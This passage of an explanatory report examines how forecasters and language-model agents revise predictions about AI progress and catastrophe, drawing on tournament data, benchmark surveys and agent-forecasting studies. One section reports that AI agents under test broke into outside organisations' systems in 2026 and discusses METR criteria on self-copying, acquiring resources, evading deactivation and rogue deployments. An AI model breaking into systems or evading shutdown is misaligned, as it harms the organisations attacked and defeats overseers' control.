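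If METR reported these abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, widening the gap between them from 22.7 points to about 30. If METR did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that METR would report the abilities, and put the expected gap at 21.5 points. (A plain weighted average of the rounded figures gives 21.7.) The best crux in the study would therefore be expected to reduce the disagreement by only about 5%.

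A consistent forecaster's expected future probability equals their current one, so someone at 0.1% can have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The sceptics could therefore promise a large increase only for an event they thought very unlikely. They gave the METR finding a 1% chance and said it would raise their forecast tenfold, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10.

Each group also expected to learn most from whether people on its own side changed their minds. The concerned group's most informative question for 2030 was whether the five researchers would become less worried, which would not move the median sceptic at all. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would give extinction from AI at least a 5% chance in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat such a change as a sign that important new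 information has emerged. But if everyone waits for trusted colleagues to change their minds first, the group may be slow to react to news that all its members have seen.

The advance statements weren't always stable, which is a problem for any test that relies on them. In the ten-minute version of the question about two deadly AI events, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe if the events happened was 37%. In the more careful version, it was 17%. Given the chances the group assigned to the events, the likelihood ratios were about 1.8 and 0.7, so a participant who became more worried after such events would be acting consistently with the first forecast but not the second.

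### Do the break-ins of 2026 count?

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Many sceptics had said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. Yet the incidents don't clearly meet any of the criteria the participants forecast in 2023.

The METR question requires METR, or a project with similar aims, to conclude that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". A break-in may show that an agent can acquire resources, but not that it could keep running while people tried to stop it. METR came closer in a separate report. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that AI models could start "minimal rogue deployments" inside the companies that built them. That doesn't show that the models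 could survive a shutdown attempt outside those companies.

Even this carefully worded question is open to interpretation. The judges might count an agent that restarts copies of itself through several cloud accounts as avoiding deactivation, or they might expect it to withstand a determined government. One sceptic, "James", warned in 2023 that the abilities might appear in a "Yes, but only barely" form, which would give him little reason to worry. Participants who already think AI is dangerous will tend to imagine the alarming version of an event, and others the harmless one, so two people can say they would revise their forecasts differently and still agree about every concrete case.

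The Forecasting Research Institute's data files describe the cyberattack question as requiring a breach that causes at least 100 deaths or injuries. Nobody has reported harm on that scale from the break-ins, and it would barely have changed the median participant's forecast anyway.

The closest match is the question of whether a developer will try to disable or destroy one of its own AI systems that cost at least $10 million to develop, after the system has shown "power-seeking behavior". A lenient judge might count a break-in as power-seeking and halting the agents as disabling the system. In that case, the participants' numbers imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in both groups. This would raise the concerned group's median from 20% at the end of the project to 29%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.19%.

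The institute does not appear to have published a repeat survey of the 22 participants, so nobody can yet say whether they changed their minds as they said they would. Most of the questions will stay open until 2030 unless they resolve "yes" sooner.

A survey on biological risks could be used for the same test. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it crossed it in early 2025. When a risk is small, making it two to five times as likely is almost the same as applying a likelihood ratio between 2 and 5. The institute could ask the same people to estimate the risk again, without reminding them of their earlier answers, and check whether their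 estimates had risen by that much.

### Short-term forecasts that came in low

Without repeat surveys, the best available evidence comes from comparing how wrong forecasters' short-term predictions were with how much they later revised their long-term ones.

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast how well AI would score by June 2025 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on two other tests, MMLU and QuALITY. AI did better than most of them expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in September 2025 that the experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the actual results, and that the superforecasters had underestimated progress more. A secondary account, You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, gives the superforecasters' figure as 9.7%.

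Later forecasts have a mixed record. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, forecast AI progress in 2025. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results.

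| Who forecast | What they forecast | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's 421 respondents | Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| The same | Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| The same | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
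| The same | Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem, 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | When AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The last result has not yet been formally validated, which could take years. Even so, a forecast that may be 28 years off is a remarkable miss for specialists answering in December 2024. Todd also forecast this poorly, giving it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

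Epoch's respondents predicted most of the benchmark results well, so they had little reason to revise their forecasts when those results came in. They did have reason to revise after seeing revenue, which they had underestimated by almost half. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

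Todd explains his own errors in a way that others could check. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. He also tended to treat a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when it was closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. This is his own assessment, but two of his five formal forecasts fell outside his stated ranges, and both predicted much slower progress than occurred.

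### What the panel revised

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times.

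Experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of technologies, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that in nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants changed their forecasts by no more than one level.

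The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts. If Todd is right that they had underestimated recent progress most, we would expect a larger change from people who learn from their errors. They also started lower, so some of their rise could be a drift towards the majority view.

Respondents also estimated the chance of AGI before 2100, as judged by a majority of the panel. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median estimate was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

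These dates look late given the short-term misses, but they don't show whether anyone failed to update. To determine that, the institute would need the same people's earlier answers to the same question, and preferably their account of what evidence would have changed their minds.

When the survey opened, the best AI systems could complete software tasks about 1.5 hours long 80% of the time. The panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the doubling time to four months that same April, though for tasks that AI completes half the time. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours at the 80% level.

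### Stubbornness or weak evidence

Forecasters who are surprised by a benchmark result but hardly change their long-term views may be stubborn, or they may have good reason to think that such results are weak evidence about strategic outcomes.

A forecaster might give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance and then see AI solve a famous mathematics problem decades ahead of schedule. If they think this result is twice as likely in futures where AGI arrives by 2050 as in futures where it doesn't, their forecast should rise to 57%. If they think it is 1.1 times as likely, their forecast should rise only to 42%. A new forecast of 42% could therefore come from someone who believes the ratio is 2 but updates too little, or from someone who believes it is 1.1 and updates consistently. Readers can distinguish the two only if the forecaster stated the ratio in advance.

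On existential catastrophe, the advance statements from 2023 support the more charitable explanation. The concerned group gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. If these satisfy the study's rules, both groups were badly surprised. But their advance statements implied likelihood ratios of about 0.8 for the concerned group and 1.2 for the sceptics, so their forecasts of catastrophe should hardly change. The sceptics had also given a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. They doubted that such an AI would destroy humanity within the century, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about that.

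Even someone who takes the short-term record seriously should revise their long-term forecast only modestly. Suppose an outsider trusts the tournament's experts and superforecasters equally, and so averages the experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI with the superforecasters' 0.38% to get 1.7%. The experts gave the later benchmark results roughly 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outsider's trust in the experts should therefore rise from 50% to 71%, which raises the forecast of extinction to about 2.3%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Even if the experts kept predicting benchmarks better, the outsider's forecast could not rise above the experts' 3%. The calculation also assumes that people who are right about benchmarks are more likely to be right about extinction, which may be false.

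A forecast can also stay stable because two large revisions cancel out. For example, fast progress might double the odds of a catastrophe while a stronger government response halves them. In spring 2023, when AI was improving quickly, some of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts because regulators were paying attention.

None of this excuses low forecasts of the benchmarks themselves, because the panel could forecast how long a task AI would handle by the end of 2026 without deciding what the answer meant for humanity. A forecaster who had learned from the previous year should have given more weight to the faster trend. The revenue forecasts are also hard to reconcile with the charitable explanation, because revenue measures how much customers will pay for AI, and it grew faster than even Epoch's unusually bullish respondents expected. So forecasters seem to have been slow to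 learn how fast AI was improving, though their small revisions about catastrophe may well have been reasonable.

The monthly panel could test this. Before a major METR report, the organisers could pick half the panel at random and ask them how likely AGI by 2040 would be under each of several possible findings. After the report, they would ask everyone for a new forecast. If that half changed their forecasts more than the rest did, the rest probably underreacted to evidence they would have taken seriously a month earlier.

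## Whether language models can do the updating

People rarely revise forecasts as often as formal updating requires. The average tournament participant revised once per question, and the CIA's analysts needed several days for each round of their reports on possible wars. A scenario map with five scenarios and 40 signposts needs 200 likelihoods, and someone has to keep checking whether any signpost has appeared. A language model could take over this work. Enthusiasts hope it could read every relevant news item, record its reasons and revise hundreds of linked questions every day.

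Sceptics suspect that models only summarise the news. An accurate summary of a report on US-China talks may not show whether a 20% forecast of an agreement should rise to 22% or to 43%. To decide that, the model also has to judge how likely the talks would have been if no agreement were coming.

### Scanning with AI

Foresight teams already use AI to gather and sort information. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (World Economic Forum and OECD, 2025) reports on a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries, two thirds of whom used AI in their work. Of these AI users, 69% used it to find or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning. Fewer used it for prediction. Even in civil society groups, where this use was most common, only a third of AI users did so.

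Most respondents used AI to gather and summarise material. This saved some time, but an expert still had to check the results. A smaller group used it to criticise their ideas and suggest alternatives. Very few had built it into the whole process, with tools that collect documents and detect signals automatically.

Many respondents worried about invented facts, hidden reasoning and bias. They also thought AI relies too heavily on existing knowledge, which is a serious fault when scanning for weak signals, since these may point to a future that nobody has described yet. The survey recorded the opinions of members of foresight networks, so it can't show whether AI finds signals that people miss.

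### Comparing a model's revisions with the crowd's

EvolveCast, a test from September 2025, examines how language models weigh new information. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had at least 100 forecasts. They removed comments that were very short or written by bots, and treated each remaining new comment as a sign that news had arrived. They then searched for articles from the week before the comment and kept the one most similar to it. This gave 1,613 question-article pairs.

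A model first rated the event's likelihood from 1 to 10 as of the day the question opened, then rated it again as of the day of the news, with the headline added. The researchers compared the change in the model's rating with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

They used the crowd because the final outcome would be an unfair standard for a single revision. Suppose an event has a 20% chance and minor news justifies raising the forecast to 22%. If the event happens, scoring by outcome would favour a model that had jumped to 90% over one that had moved to 22%.

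The six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and three of them had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. When the models rated likelihoods, the direction of change in their ratings (up, down or no change) matched the crowd's only 22 to 35% of the time. Guessing at random among the three directions would match 33% of the time. The models with reasoning training did better than their counterparts without it, but even the best barely beat guessing. When the researchers asked only which way the forecast should move, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time.

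The models' changes typically differed from the crowd's by about 15 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models moved too little, but their error measures can't show this because they square the differences, which treats moving too little and too much alike. The direction-only test supports the conclusion better, because the larger models chose no change too often.

The larger models did worse when given more news. With every headline since the question opened, one model's match with the crowd fell from 35% to 32%, and another's fell from 34% to 30%. Their outputs more often indicated movement when the crowd's forecast had not changed. This suggests that giving a model all the available news may not improve its forecasts.

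But the crowd's shift is a weak standard. It reflects everything that happened since the question opened, so even a perfect forecaster who saw only the latest headline would often disagree with it. The crowd may also move because a deadline is closer or somebody has clarified the rules, or stay still because people have stopped revising. A model using a scale from 1 to 10 can't report a change of three percentage points. EvolveCast's formula for converting the crowd's forecasts also turns 90% into 70% and 100% into 73%, which shrinks some of the crowd's largest moves. EvolveCast is therefore good evidence that small models from 2024 and early 2025 updated badly, but little evidence about the much larger systems of 2026.

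### Agents that write down their beliefs

Many of the newer systems are agents, which search, read and calculate over many steps before giving a forecast. An ordinary agent keeps everything in one growing transcript, where old and repeated search results can crowd out more important information. Some researchers therefore make the agent keep a belief state, a short written record of its current forecast and the reasons for it.

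The agent in Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps a record containing a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The model rewrites this record at each of up to ten steps, then chooses whether to search again, open a page, fetch data or submit a forecast. It produces each new probability directly rather than calculating it with a formula, much as a human forecaster would.

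Murphy published the steps for a question on whether WorldAtlas, a reference website, would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed that January. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that would justify each change.

| Step | Forecast | What the agent did | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Nothing yet | – |
| 1 | 5% | Searched for the renaming and noted that such attempts usually fail | 1/19 |
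| 2 | 65% | Opened a WorldAtlas page and noted Trump's order and a changed label on Google Maps | 35 |
| 3 to 9 | 65% | Kept searching, and found signs that WorldAtlas used fixed map images | 1 |
| 10 | 28% | Submitted, reasoning that such sites take one to three years to update | 1/5 |

WorldAtlas did not make the change in time, so 28% was a better forecast than 65%, but the agent updated poorly on the way to it. Trump's order was the reason anyone would ask the question, so a careful forecaster would have allowed for it before dropping to 5%. The agent made its last revision without a new search. It already had the evidence about fixed images but didn't use it until it had to answer.

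The squared changes, including the final move to zero, add up to 0.78, while a forecast that starts at 50% should accumulate 0.25 on average. One trace isn't enough to show that the agent overreacts, but anyone with the records for hundreds of questions could run the test that Augenblick and Rabin ran on people.

The agent attempted this question five times, and in the other four attempts it missed the problem with the map images. The five forecasts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

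### Does the written record help?

Murphy compared agents with and without a belief state on about 200 questions from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. The questions came from forecasting sites and betting markets. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on 126 Polymarket questions in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. The Brier scores below use the 0 to 1 scale, with Murphy's converted from a different index.

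| Test | Model | Without a belief state | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Murphy | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| Murphy | GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| Chai and colleagues | Qwen3.6 | 0.221 | 0.193 |

Murphy's scores are much lower partly because the agents could see the current market or crowd forecast. Copying that forecast would have scored about 0.034. Without a belief state, all three models did worse than the forecast on average. With a belief state, the two Gemini models did better than the forecast, though in Murphy's main comparison the improvement could be due to chance. On questions about statistics such as share prices, the belief state made little difference to any of the models.

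The gain for Qwen3.6 is harder to attribute to the record. Whenever this agent writes a record, the software deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the question and the record alone. The shorter transcript may have helped as much as the record did.

Chai and colleagues also tracked how forecasts changed as research went on. Their best agent rewrote its beliefs about four times per question, and its average Brier score on the Polymarket questions improved from 0.177 at the first record to 0.147 at the last. But on all three question sets, the score changed little over the last quarter of the updates. A second version's average confidence on ForecastBench rose from 70% to 75%, while its score worsened slightly.

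A few late discoveries can matter without showing up in an average. The best agent first gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a certain week, because it had found a high of $189.33. It later learned that only prices after the prediction market was created counted, and it lowered its forecast to 45%. The answer was no, so stopping early would have saved some computing but left a very bad forecast.

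### Returning to a question weeks later

A strategic forecast has to stay up to date for years, so updating between research sessions matters more than updating within one. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to forecast the same event on several dates before its outcome. One version kept a notebook of beliefs and evidence from date to date, while the other started afresh each time.

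The model forecast slightly better when it started afresh than when it used its notebook. On 230 events, each with three or four forecast dates on average, it scored 0.626 starting afresh and 0.630 with the notebook, on the 0 to 2 scale where lower is better. On another set, the scores were 0.528 and 0.545. These gaps are small enough to be chance, but a system that updates properly should benefit from its earlier work. Ye and colleagues suggest that the notebook didn't help because their training rewarded each forecast separately and did not reward notes that improved later ones.

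They also separated finding evidence from weighing it, by giving different models fixed sets of articles. Scores improved by 0.011 to 0.016 when the articles came from the trained agent instead of the untrained one. They improved by about 0.06 when the trained model read the same articles in place of the untrained one. But the trained model was already 0.035 better with no articles, so more than half of the 0.06 gain came from more sensible starting probabilities. The rest suggests that training can teach a model to weigh evidence somewhat better, which counts against the strongest version of the sceptics' view.

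### Keeping linked forecasts coherent

The probabilities in a scenario map must also be consistent with each other. In the earlier five-scenario example, the likelihoods imply a 37.5% chance that an official US-China channel will open. If a model gives 50% when asked about the channel separately, its answers contradict each other, and an organiser can see this without waiting for the outcome. Consistency checks for language models have existed since 2024, and Chai and colleagues cite them. But the accuracy scores of these 2026 agents come from questions taken one at a time. Murphy warns that his agent may break the consistency rules of Bayesian inference, because the model simply predicts a new probability at each step.

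The agents trained by Ye and colleagues divide 100% among a list of outcomes that can't occur together. Doing the same for the scenarios would make their probabilities add up to 100%, but it wouldn't connect those probabilities to the signposts.

Random variation in a model's forecasts makes it harder to keep them coherent. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same market question five times, its forecasts had an average standard deviation of nine percentage points without a belief state and three with one. A three-point increase hardly matters at 40%, but it would double the 3% chance of a negotiated slowdown if no channel opens. Murphy's agent also can't normally submit a forecast below 2%, so its probabilities for a map with 60 separate scenarios would add up to at least 120%.

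Software could enforce coherence by asking the model only for priors and likelihoods and multiplying them itself. This is Edwards's division of labour with a model in place of the experts. Murphy tried a version in which a model rated, from 0 to 10, how typical each batch of search results would be if the event was going to happen, and again if it was not. Murphy then added 0.5 to each rating and divided the first by the second to get the likelihood ratio. Ratings of 8 and 4 would give 8.5/4.5, or 1.9.

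Because search results overlap, Murphy multiplied the logarithm of every ratio by a fraction. For the most accurate version, 0.35 worked best, which turns a ratio of 3 into about 1.5.

| Method, on the same 80 questions | Brier score, 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|
| The agent's own revisions | 0.088 |
| Best version of the formula | 0.117 |
| Never updating | 0.136 |

The formula was more accurate than never updating but clearly less accurate than the agent's own revisions, even though Murphy had chosen the fractions using the same 80 questions, which favoured the formula. In one version, the best fraction was zero, so the forecasts were most accurate when they ignored the evidence. Asking a model directly for the likelihood ratio worked even less well, because the answers were exaggerated and often pointed in the wrong direction.

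Edwards found that people judged single pieces of evidence fairly well but combined them badly. Murphy's results suggest the opposite for these models. The test was hard, though, because batches of search results averaged over 7,500 characters and a rating of how typical a batch looks is not a probability. A signpost with exact resolution criteria should be easier to judge, and a team could write down its likelihoods before the event. Whether models judge such signposts better would need a separate test.

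### Contests with human forecasters

Current systems come close to good human forecasts on short-term questions. On the 126 Polymarket questions, the best agent trained by Chai and colleagues scored 0.147, against 0.134 for market prices when forecasts were due. GPT-5.5, working as an ordinary agent without a belief state, scored 0.205. Traders can use AI too, so market prices are not a purely human benchmark.

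Superforecasters are a better benchmark for human skill. In the first half of 2026, the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.102, while the median of the superforecasters' forecasts had a lower (better) score of 0.085. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the site, expected AI to match the superforecasters in January 2027.

An AI also won the Metaculus Cup in 2026, a contest with human entrants. But luck helps decide who comes first in a single contest, and the winner only has to beat each of the other entrants, not their combined forecast, which is usually harder to beat.

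Few of the questions in these tests resemble strategic ones. The Polymarket set covered a single week and included a question about whether a character in a television series would say "leprechaun". Murphy's questions about statistics resolved after 7, 30 or 90 days. Such questions often have many past cases to learn from, and an agent may find a market price to start from, but a question about a decisive lead in AI has neither.

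An agent that forecasts strategic AI outcomes also has no past answers to train on. Ye and colleagues improved their agent with the outcomes of 1,028 events. Chai and colleagues didn't need outcomes because they had another model grade the reasoning without knowing them, including whether each change in probability was proportionate to the new evidence. Developers could train an agent on strategic questions in the same way, but it would learn the grading model's idea of a proportionate change, and nobody knows whether that idea is right for those questions.
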